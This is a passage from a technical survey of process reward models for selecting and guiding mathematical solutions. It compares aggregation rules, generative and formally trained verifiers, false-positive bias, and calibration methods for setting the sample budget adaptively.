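Some of the mismatch between step accuracy and best-of-N results could come from the rule that combines the step scores. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) held the solutions and step scores fixed and changed only that rule. It mainly compares the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which is the $T$-th root of the product for a solution of $T$ steps. Taking the root removes the product's automatic penalty for length.

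With Qwen's PRM and 32 solutions per question from QwQ-32B-Preview, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K questions and 216 of 500 MATH-500 questions. This hardly affected accuracy. Both rules gave 447 right answers on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. In most disagreements, both chosen solutions had the right answer.

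Zheng also tested the effect of removing a necessary step from a solution. Deleting a step with a score below 1 raises the product of the step scores as long as the other scores stay the same. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, removing the 0.7 raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65 but the geometric mean only from 0.82 to 0.87. In the experiment, the reward model rescored the shortened solution, which then replaced another candidate in the pool. Across seven reward models and two test sets, this changed the selected solution more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by an average of 9.9 percentage points. With Qwen's PRM, the difference was only 1.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH-500, small enough to be due to chance.

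The product rule's extra instability showed no steady trend with difficulty. It was 10.7 points on the easiest MATH problems and 11.3 on the hardest, counting only cases where both rules first chose a correct answer. Aggregation therefore doesn't seem to explain why PRMs do worse on harder problems, at least within MATH. Zheng worked alone and has withdrawn some earlier claims, including results for eight samples, so independent replication would be useful.

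### Which change costs more

Reward models' measured performance drops more on harder questions than on other models' solutions. F1 falls by 16 to 24 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH for three widely used PRMs, and the best of them also ranks whole AIME solutions less reliably than MATH ones. Song, Ma and colleagues found no comparable effect from changing the generator's family in the pairings they tested. But the drop can be severe in particular cases: Snell and colleagues found a PRM trained on GPT-4's solutions largely ineffective on PaLM 2's. The effect of changing the generator is also much less certain than that of harder questions, because few of these experiments change the generator while keeping its ability the same.

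It is hard to measure how much worse PRMs judge individual steps on harder questions, because other things that change with difficulty also make them look worse. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which give a PRM more chances to err. If a PRM judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it accepts 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 46% of correct fifteen-step ones. Correct solutions are also rarer on hard problems, which lowers best-of-N accuracy even when the PRM's error rates stay the same.

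Leaked test questions would have the opposite effect. Some MATH problems come from older AIME papers, and Kapoor and colleagues tested on AIME problems from many years, so their PRM may have been trained on a few of the test problems. The underlying language models' pretraining data may also have included published Olympiad solutions. A PRM that has memorised the right answer can score well without checking the argument, and it would do worse on problems that are both hard and new.

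## Whether better-trained reward models keep the curve rising

Much of the evidence for a ceiling comes from reward models that newer ones have outperformed. Brown and colleagues used the general-purpose ArmoRM, and the PRM that discarded so many correct solutions in Yu and colleagues' searches was trained on the noisy Math-Shepherd labels. Perhaps the ceiling reflects the limits of those models and will rise as training improves.

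Better training can raise the accuracy ceiling in the earlier formula by increasing $t/f$, the ratio of the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. With $t=0.9$ and a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time, cutting $f$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 32% to 83%. But accuracy still levels off below 100% unless $f$ reaches zero.

### Reward models that write out their checks

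A discriminative PRM outputs a score directly, using a fixed amount of compute, so it can't work longer on a difficult step. A generative PRM writes out a check before giving its verdict, so it can use more compute on the same solution by writing several independent checks and averaging their scores, or by reviewing its first check.

*Process Reward Models That Think*, by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, introduces ThinkPRM, a generative PRM that needs very few step labels. The researchers had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks of moderate length in which every verdict matched the human label, and fine-tuned smaller reasoning models on these checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a discriminative PRM, DiscPRM, from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in the PRM800K training set.

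The small number of labels is slightly misleading, because the base models had already learned to reason at length about mathematics. Fine-tuning partly taught them to finish checking a solution and give a verdict. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict on 13% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 19% of the Omni-MATH ones, often because it kept repeating its reasoning or tried to solve the problem itself. After fine-tuning, both figures fell to 2.3%.

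Step labels still helped select the training checks. Khalifa and colleagues compared training on 65,000 checks that matched the human labels on every step with training on 128,000 that matched only on whether the solution was correct. The smaller set produced a clearly better PRM for beam search on MATH. Because beam search uses the PRM's verdict at every step, this result doesn't show whether step labels matter as much for best-of-N.

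### ThinkPRM on physics and programming

ThinkPRM and DiscPRM were trained only on mathematics, so physics and programming questions test them on unfamiliar subjects. On 86 physics questions from GPQA, DiscPRM's accuracy dropped sharply at 32 samples, and the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat it by 8 points. On 200 LiveCodeBench problems, ThinkPRM led by 4.5 points. Its advantage over the other selection methods was greatest at the larger sample sizes.

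These leads amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems, so they are only suggestive. But DiscPRM's fall on physics resembles the falling GPQA curves that Hou and colleagues found with their PRMs.

Khalifa and colleagues use "best-of-N" to mean weighted voting, except on AIME. On the multiple-choice physics questions, weighted voting guards against single inflated scores. Programs rarely match, so on LiveCodeBench it comes close to picking the program with the highest score. The programming result is therefore the better test of best-of-N in the strict sense.

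Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its results on MATH but made them somewhat worse outside mathematics. DiscPRM was trained on 98,000 mathematics solutions, so some of its weakness on physics and code may come from the amount of mathematics training rather than from giving a number without a written check. Testing a DiscPRM trained on 1,000 solutions on the same physics and programming questions would help separate the two explanations.

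ThinkPRM matched or beat DiscPRM at every sample size on 100 MATH problems, with up to 32 solutions each, and beat it on AIME 2024. Most of its advantage on MATH came from difficulty levels 3 to 5. The researchers also sorted physics questions into four groups by how often the generator solved them, and ThinkPRM helped on all but the easiest group. Each group had about 20 questions, so one question changes a group's result by roughly 5 points.

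The ThinkPRM results are stronger evidence than most that gains continue on unfamiliar problems, but only up to a few dozen samples. Khalifa and colleagues compare ThinkPRM with other ways of choosing an answer but not with coverage, so it is unclear how much of the selection gap it closes.

Extra checking also has limits. ThinkPRM was more accurate on MATH when it averaged four checks per solution than when it used one, but eight did little better than four. Making the model reconsider, by adding phrases such as "Let's verify again" to its reasoning, worked about as well as averaging when both used the same number of tokens.

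More checks can't correct an error that the model makes every time. ThinkPRM's scores also tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves many candidates almost tied. After marking one step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong.

### GenPRM and checks that run code

GenPRM, by Zhao and colleagues, writes an analysis of each step and then a short Python program to test it. The system runs the program, and the model reads the output before judging the step.

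Most of the benefit comes from the written analysis. With eight checks per step, GenPRM averaged 80.5 on ProcessBench. It scored 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis, while a version trained on the same data to answer without reasoning scored 60.0.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how they labelled the training steps. They labelled a step good if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it, instead of giving it a hard label of 1 if any continuation from it succeeded. A step that cuts the success rate from 50% to 30% therefore counts as bad, although its hard label would almost certainly be 1. They then discarded every solution on which a language-model judge disagreed with any of these labels, which removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 examples, all from MATH. The new labelling rule added 2 points to the ProcessBench average.

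Repeated checking helped more on hard problems. For the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM, going from one check to eight added 2.3 points on the easier GSM8K and 7.0 on the harder Omni-MATH.

Zhao and colleagues also tested GenPRM with more solutions per problem than ThinkPRM's best-of-N test used. They drew up to 256 solutions per problem on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12B. GenPRM beat the other PRMs, and its lead grew with more solutions and more checks. It also worked well on Gemma's solutions, although it was trained only on solutions from a Qwen model.

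This is good evidence that better checking makes large samples more useful on harder problems and with an unfamiliar generator. But the reported trend is GenPRM's growing lead over other PRMs, which could come from their curves flattening or falling, so GenPRM's own accuracy may not still be rising at 256 samples. The selection gap may not be narrowing either, because coverage also rises with the number of samples. AIME accuracy is also imprecise, since a single problem changes it by more than 3 points.

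A generator can also use a written check to correct its solution. In another test, generators revised their solutions using GenPRM's critiques. Averaged over two generators and four mathematics test sets, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.8% after one round and 51.5% after three. When the generators used their own critiques instead, accuracy reached only 46.1% after three rounds.

### More checking or more candidates

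Written checks can use more tokens than the solutions they judge, so a fair comparison has to count both. Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy on AMC 2023 against the total number of tokens. Majority voting was more accurate at small budgets, but GenPRM with extra checks overtook it at large ones. This is probably because the first extra votes improve accuracy while using few tokens, but voting soon approaches its limit, after which only new information about which solutions are correct can help.

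Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*, took the idea further by using reasoning models as judges without training them to judge. The model checks the whole solution once, checks each step separately, or does both, in which case the final score is the average of the two. The researchers tested these judges with three generators on seven sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. A single sample was correct 38.2% of the time, and best-of-N gave these averages:

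| Judge | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork ORM, 27B | 41.8 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 42.9 | 45.4 | 48.2 |
| Reasoning model, 32B, whole solution | 43.9 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Reasoning model, 32B, each step | 43.6 | 46.9 | 50.3 |
| Reasoning model, 32B, both | 44.4 | 48.5 | 52.0 |

The reasoning model's lead grew with the number of samples. Between 4 and 8 samples, the combined judge gained 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM and 1.4 for the ORM.

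Kim and colleagues ran the ORMs and PRMs up to 64 samples, where their curves slowed, flattened or fell. Reasoning judges with 8 samples beat them by 4.3 to 6.6 points at a similar compute budget. This supports the claim that a team with a fixed budget can do better by checking a few solutions well than by checking many poorly. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that reasoning judges reduce the risk of over-optimisation, because they tested the judges with only 8 samples, and the ORMs and PRMs were also still improving at 8.

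How well this works depends on the sizes of the two models. Kim and colleagues estimate compute as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter generator writes 1,000 tokens per solution and a 32-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000 tokens per check. Each check then uses about 14 times as much compute as the solution, so generating and checking 8 solutions takes as much compute as generating about 118 without checks. Majority voting over those 118 is an obvious alternative, but the main comparison doesn't include it. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, each check would use only about 1.4 times as much compute as the solution.

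The same work measures the selection gap directly for a smaller judge, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen, which made both kinds of check. The table shows three of the four generators, one of which is the judge itself. The last column gives the share of the distance between one-sample accuracy and coverage that selection recovered:

| Test set | Generator | One sample | Best-of-8 | Coverage at 8 | Recovered |
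|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Llama-3.1-70B | 16.7 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 50% |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 70% |
| AMC 2023 | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.8 | 45.3 | 65.1 | 48% |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 69.9 | 45% |
| AMC 2023 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.5 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 34% |

Selection recovered a third to 70% of what was available and left a gap of 5 to 20 points. The table has no majority-voting figures, so the written checks may have contributed less than the table suggests. With only one sample size, it also can't show whether the gap shrinks or grows with more samples.

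The judge did better on hard problems when it assessed the solution as a whole, and on easier ones when it checked every step. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of step checks, which often reject solutions with correct answers. These rejections matter most when the pool contains only one or two correct solutions. The researchers examined 90 rejected solutions with correct answers and found that 44% of the steps the judge had flagged did contain errors.

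Whole-solution scores and step scores complement each other. The whole-solution scores are often all above 0.99, and the step scores then help distinguish between the solutions. Keeping only solutions with whole-solution scores above 0.99 and then choosing the one with the best step scores worked almost as well as using the average of both.

Some of the apparent weakness of older PRMs comes from how programs split solutions into steps. Most setups split at line breaks or fixed markers. When Kim and colleagues had a language model do the splitting, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score with 8 samples rose from 48.2% to 49.9% without retraining. Crude splitting may also help explain why the mathematics PRMs levelled off early on LeetCode programming problems and did worse than ORMs, though the researchers also point to the lack of code in the training data.

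### Step labels from formal proofs

Better training labels might improve a PRM without increasing the compute needed to run it. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create labels with a method called FoVer. A language model writes solutions in a formal language, and software that checks logic then labels each step.

Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A". One step infers B from "A implies B" and "A". The tool tests whether both of these could be true while B is false. They can't, so the step is valid. A second step infers C from "B" and "A implies B", when it needs "B implies C". C could be false while both of the statements it used are true, so the tool marks the step wrong.

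The resulting dataset has 40,000 step labels, half from logic puzzles and half from formal proofs about grade-school mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary language models on it and used them to choose among seven plain-language solutions. The table shows the results on tasks unlike the training data. The inference column averages two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and the puzzle column averages three tasks about schedules, shuffled objects and sorting words.

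| Reward model | Inference | MMLU-Pro without mathematics | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no PRM training | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics PRM (DeepSeek data) | 50.8 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FoVer | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no PRM training | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56.8 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FoVer | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 |

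With Llama, FoVer clearly helped on the inference tests and puzzles, where an answer follows from the information in the question. It did slightly worse than no training on MMLU-Pro, whose questions also require factual knowledge. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a reward model can't learn the rules of law or history by practicing checking deductions.

The gains were much smaller with stronger models. On five test sets used for both models, FoVer raised average accuracy by 5.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.7 with the newer Qwen3-4B. It also did little for hard mathematics. On AIME problems, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 5.2% with Llama and fell from 12.4% to 12.0% with Qwen2.5-7B.

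Exact labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one example, the FoVer model lowered the score of a step from 1.00 to 0.68 because the solution had rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which made no difference to the answer. Because every test used seven samples, FoVer does not show how accuracy changes with N or whether the selection gap narrows.

A proof checker removes the selection problem when it can test the candidate solutions directly, because it never accepts an invalid proof and any valid proof is safe to return. Unit tests do this for programs only to the extent that they are complete, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

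### Training against false positives

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace wrong acceptances to the balance of the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout. A PRM trained on these labels one step at a time can get a low loss by being generous. The researchers measured the effect on PRMBench, a test of individual step judgments:

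| PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B after retraining | 87.3% | 47.1% | 1.9 |

The Qwen PRM, which is often used in the experiments so far, accepts more than two thirds of the wrong steps. GenPRM does not share this bias and instead rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

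To retrain it, Agrawal and colleagues showed the PRM a correct step and a wrong step that could follow the same partial solution. They trained it to score the correct one higher, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a PRM can't reduce it by scoring everything highly. (They call the method PRISM, but it has no connection with the method of the same name that rewrites a pool of solutions.)

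PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong if they came too early, such as stating the roots of a quadratic equation before doing the algebra. This brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. However, this method may teach the PRM to give low scores to short but valid solutions that skip routine steps.

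The new loss and the extra data worked best together. The new loss with 12,000 pairs lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 61.1%, while the extra data with the usual loss lowered it only to 67.0%. The full method, which combines both and introduces harder pairs gradually, lowered it to 47.1%.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives set the ceiling for best-of-N, while false negatives only slow progress towards it. Their theorem proves this for judges that make only one kind of error. When a judge makes both, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on $t/f$ and these rejections reduce $t$. The retrained PRM's accuracy on correct steps fell by 8 points, but its ratio still rose from 1.4 to 1.9. If whole solutions behaved like single steps, that would raise the ceiling on a problem with a 20% success rate from about 26% to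 32%. Best-of-N also depends on the highest scores, which acceptance rates at a single cutoff don't describe.

In selection tests, the retrained PRM beat the original on MATH, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The MATH tests used a familiar generator from the Qwen family and an unfamiliar one, Llama-3.2-3B. The gains were especially large with Llama, which suggests that reducing false positives helps when the generator is unfamiliar.

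"Familiar" is only a loose description, though, because the retraining pairs came from PRM800K, whose solutions a GPT-4-based model wrote, so neither generator matched the new data. The two generators also differ in ability, which affects how much any reward model can add. Both best-of-N and guided search used weighted voting to pick the final answer, so the results don't isolate the risk from a single overrated solution. Accuracy was higher than with the original PRM, but the results don't show how much of the gap to coverage remains or whether accuracy would keep rising with many more samples.

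Agrawal and colleagues used the PRM's scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, and the scores were less helpful on harder problems. Replacing the original PRM with the retrained one raised the generator's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.0% on Olympiad problems.

Adversarial training targets the same errors by searching for outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly and adding them to its training data. Agrawal and colleagues describe one such method, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which uses a reward model's uncertainty to steer a generator towards unfamiliar outputs. They object that it assumes all these outputs are wrong. That assumption could lower best-of-N accuracy on hard problems, because the only correct solution in a large pool may well be an unusual one.

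## Whether compute can be spent well when the reward model is unreliable

Even the better-trained reward models make mistakes on unfamiliar problems, so several research groups work around these mistakes by changing how they use the scores. Some of their methods adjust how many solutions to sample for each question. This can save compute, but it can't fix the ranking when a PRM scores a wrong solution above a correct one. Other methods change which solutions are selected, by discounting uncertain scores or keeping a more varied set of partial solutions. These can raise a given generator's accuracy with the same number of samples.

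### A separate N for each question

A fixed N wastes samples on easy questions and may be too small for hard ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, set N from an estimate of how likely the generator is to solve the question. With a success rate of $p$ per sample, coverage reaches a target $C$ when the number of samples $n$ satisfies

$$1-(1-p)^n\ge C,\quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)^n\le 1-C.$$

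Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C=0.95$, that means 5 samples when $p=0.5$ and 59 when $p=0.05$.

If the PRM overestimates $p$, hard questions get too few samples. If it estimates $p$ at 0.5 when the true value is 0.05, the system stops after 5 samples, and the chance that at least one is correct is 23% instead of 95%. Underestimating $p$ only wastes compute. If the two values were swapped, the system would draw 59 samples where 5 would be enough.

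PRMs tend to overestimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed. Park and colleagues had six generators continue partial solutions several times each and compared the share of continuations that succeeded with the PRM's scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores were too high on MATH-500 and usually much further off on AIME.

One reason is that a PRM trained to judge correctness should give a high score to a sound opening on an AIME problem, even if the generator will probably go wrong later. The PRM also has no information about which generator will finish the solution, so it can't lower the score for a weak one.

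### Calibration by quantile regression

Calibration means adjusting the scores to match the observed success rates. For each generator, Park and colleagues took 500 MATH training questions, sampled 8 solutions to each, and continued every partial solution 8 times. They then fine-tuned a small part of the PRM to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate because the true rate should fall below it only one time in ten.

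For quantile $\beta$, the training loss compares the prediction $\hat r$ with the measured rate $\tilde p$:

$$\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down. The formula for $n$ then uses this low estimate as $p$.

The table shows calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success on a scale from 0 to 1. The "after" figures use the median prediction.

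| Generator | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

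The improvement on AIME is striking because all the calibration questions came from MATH. Simpler corrections, such as rescaling every score by the same factor, carried over less well to AIME. But a PRM can have a low calibration error without distinguishing between questions. Llama-3.2-1B gets only 0.4% of its AIME attempts right, so a PRM that always predicted zero would be almost perfectly calibrated for that model.

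Park and colleagues then used the calibrated scores to set N, with a target of $C=0.99$ and a maximum of 64 samples. The original PRM still picked the winner. "Samples used" is the average share of the 64:

| Generator | MATH-500, fixed 64 | MATH-500, adaptive | Samples used | AIME, fixed 64 | AIME, adaptive | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
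| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH-500, the adaptive rule used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Some of that reduction in samples may not require calibration, because best-of-N often levels off early on familiar problems, and a smaller fixed N might have done nearly as well.

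On AIME, the rule saved almost no samples. It uses all 64 whenever the cautious estimate of $p$ is below about 7%, as it evidently was for nearly every question. Accuracy rose for three generators and fell for three, but these differences are probably mostly noise. With Llama-3.2-1B, the two methods drew the same number of samples and still differed by one problem out of 60. A 4% cut in samples is also far too small to explain the drop of almost 9 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

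The rule sets the number of samples, N, before the generator has written anything, so the PRM has to score the question alone. Without calibration, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave nearly every question a score close to 1, so the system drew little more than one sample per question and accuracy was no better than with a single sample.

### Good calibration with poor ranking

The formula for $n$ makes the pool likely to contain a correct solution, but this helps only if the PRM selects it. The PRM in the earlier calculations accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. On a question with $p=0.05$, 59 samples give 95% coverage but only about 32% accuracy with this PRM, and 16 samples already give 29%. The formula therefore allocates most of the compute to the questions where an imperfect PRM benefits least from it.

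Park and colleagues also tested ReasonEval-7B, a PRM whose scores they found fairly well calibrated from the start, but it was poor at choosing answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 75.6% of MATH-500 problems with one sample, but only 62.8% when ReasonEval chose among 64. Setting N adaptively raised accuracy to 70.2% with an average of about 11 samples, which was still worse than using a single sample. The Qwen PRM's scores were badly inflated but ranked answers well.

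Rescaling all the step scores in the same way can change the ranking of solutions only when a solution's score is the average or product of its step scores, and the new ranking may not be better.

In beam search, using less compute sometimes came with much higher accuracy. An adaptive version of the method varies how many continuations the generator writes for each partial solution. On the 60 AIME problems, fixed beam search solved 8 with each of the two R1-Distill generators, while the adaptive version solved 18 and 19 with about half the generations. This may be because writing fewer continuations gives the PRM fewer chances to discard a good partial solution. But each result comes from a single run, and with Qwen2.5-7B the adaptive version solved two fewer problems than fixed beam search.

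### The optimal-transport version

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the fixed quantiles with a full probability distribution over $p$. It uses optimal transport, a method for learning a map from one distribution to another, to turn the PRM's scores into success rates. Unlike quantile regression, this method guarantees that a higher quantile never gets a smaller value than a lower one.

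Using the whole distribution of $p$ instead of only its average can change the sample budget a lot. Suppose that $p$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. Putting the average, 0.275, into the formula for $C=0.95$ gives 10 samples. But after 10 samples, coverage is almost 100% in the first case and only 40% in the second, or about 70% on average. Averaging coverage over both possibilities, as Ma and colleagues do, gives 45 samples.

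Ma and colleagues also trained on MATH problems and tested on AIME, and the results depended on the PRM. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the calibration error on AIME fell by an average of 52% across six generators, compared with 25% for their version of quantile regression. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, the error rose by an average of 48%, and quantile regression did slightly worse. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the error rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Corrections learned on familiar problems can therefore make the scores less accurate on unfamiliar ones. They warn that the method is sensitive to distribution shift and can't repair a PRM whose ranking is unreliable.

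With the Qwen PRM, accuracy rose smoothly as the calibrated method drew more samples, except for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where it stayed near zero. With uncalibrated scores, accuracy stayed flat because the number of samples barely changed between settings. The calibrated method's advantage therefore comes largely from drawing more samples, and doesn't show that the method beats a fixed N with the same average number of samples.

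### BetaPRM and the reliability of each score

Calibration as described so far mainly affects how many solutions the system samples. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, use uncertainty to choose among solutions as well. Their BetaPRM predicts two numbers for each step, a success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$ that expresses how sure the prediction is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

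$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2 if $\kappa=3$ and 0.05 if $\kappa=63$. An ordinary PRM outputs 0.8 in both cases.

Ordinary training on soft labels treats 12 successes in 16 continuations as a target of exactly 0.75, although another 16 could easily have produced 10 or 14. BetaPRM instead learns to give the observed count a high probability. A narrow curve scores best if it is centred near the observed rate and worst if it is centred far away, so a wide curve is safer when the outcome is hard to predict. A further penalty discourages high confidence where $\mu$ differs from the observed rate.

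To choose an answer, the program scores each solution by averaging $\mu$ over its steps and subtracting a penalty for the share of steps with high $\sigma$. If two solutions have the same average $\mu$, the program picks the one with the smaller share of uncertain steps.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics questions with images. With 16 candidates per question, it beat a standard PRM trained on the same data by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. Both PRMs chose from the same candidates, so this is a gain in selection rather than a saving in compute. BetaPRM did about as well as the standard PRM at finding wrong steps, so the gain doesn't seem to come from better error detection. The experiment changed both the training loss and the selection rule, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

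The generator, InternVL2.5-8B, was also familiar, because models from the same series had produced the continuations in the training data.

### BayesianPRM and cautious averaging

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error. Let $r$ be the PRM's score, $q_1$ the true success rate of the model that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ that of the model now in use. Then

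$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

The first part is the PRM's own error, which grows on unfamiliar questions. The second comes from the difference in ability between the two models, and it makes the score too high when the model in use is the weaker of the two.

BayesianPRM puts 20 scoring heads on top of one language model. A small extra network learns from held-out data which heads to trust for a given partial solution. The method then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is that head's score. If two equally trusted heads give 0.9 and 0.8, the final score is 0.81 rather than the plain average of 0.85. If both give 0.9, it stays at 0.9. The method therefore marks a solution down where the heads disagree, but it can't correct an error that they all share.

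These are the average accuracies of best-of-16 on four sets of questions with images. DreamPRM is a competing method that weights some parts of the training data more than others.

| Selection method | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 51.79 | 49.39 |
| Majority voting | 54.32 | 52.19 |
| Standard PRM | 54.96 | 52.24 |
| BetaPRM | 55.65 | 52.35 |
| DreamPRM | 55.58 | 52.30 |
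| BayesianPRM | 56.50 | 53.05 |

With InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM beat the standard PRM by 1.5 points and each rival by just under one point. With Qwen3-VL-8B, which is from a different family than the models used to produce the training labels, it beat all of them by 0.7 to 0.8 points. Retraining the PRMs with different random seeds typically changed the result on a single test set by about as much, so the advantage is small, though it appears with both generators. BetaPRM beat the standard PRM by 0.7 points with InternVL3-8B and 0.1 points with Qwen3-VL-8B, much less than in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

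The calibration results again did not match the accuracy results. With InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM cut the standard PRM's average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186 but raised selection accuracy by only 1.5 points. BetaPRM had a higher calibration error than the standard PRM, 0.286, but still chose better answers. Qiao and colleagues also used the scores to set the number of samples for each question, up to 16, which lowered BayesianPRM's accuracy from 56.50% to 56.07%. They did not test more than 16 samples, so it is unknown whether BayesianPRM's advantage would grow with more.

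### Keeping dissimilar partial solutions

In guided search, a PRM that overrates one flawed idea can fill the whole beam with versions of it. The maximin search of Joo and Klabjan guards against this by choosing partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. At each step it looks for the set of $m$ candidates that maximises

$$\sum_i s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}},$$

where both sums run over the chosen candidates, $s_i$ is a PRM score, and $K_{ij}$ measures similarity between 0 and 1. The program computes the similarity from the PRM's internal representation of the text and sets $B$ from how much the scores vary within a solution. Under the assumption that the PRM makes similar errors on similar text, the second term is the largest error that the chosen set could have in total.

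Suppose the search keeps two candidates and $B=0.5$. Two near-copies with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 add up to 1.78, and the penalty is $0.5\sqrt4=1$, which leaves 0.78. Two unrelated candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.70 add up to 1.60, but the penalty is $0.5\sqrt2\approx0.71$, which leaves 0.89. Maximin search therefore keeps the unrelated pair, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies.

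Joo and Klabjan tested two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. They report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over beam search guided by the same PRM. These must be relative figures, because the largest gain in any of their comparisons is 7.8 points. Averaging their results over both generators and both budgets gives the following:

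| Test set | Gain over PRM beam search, points | Same gain, relative | Gain over best-of-N, points |
|---|---|---|---|
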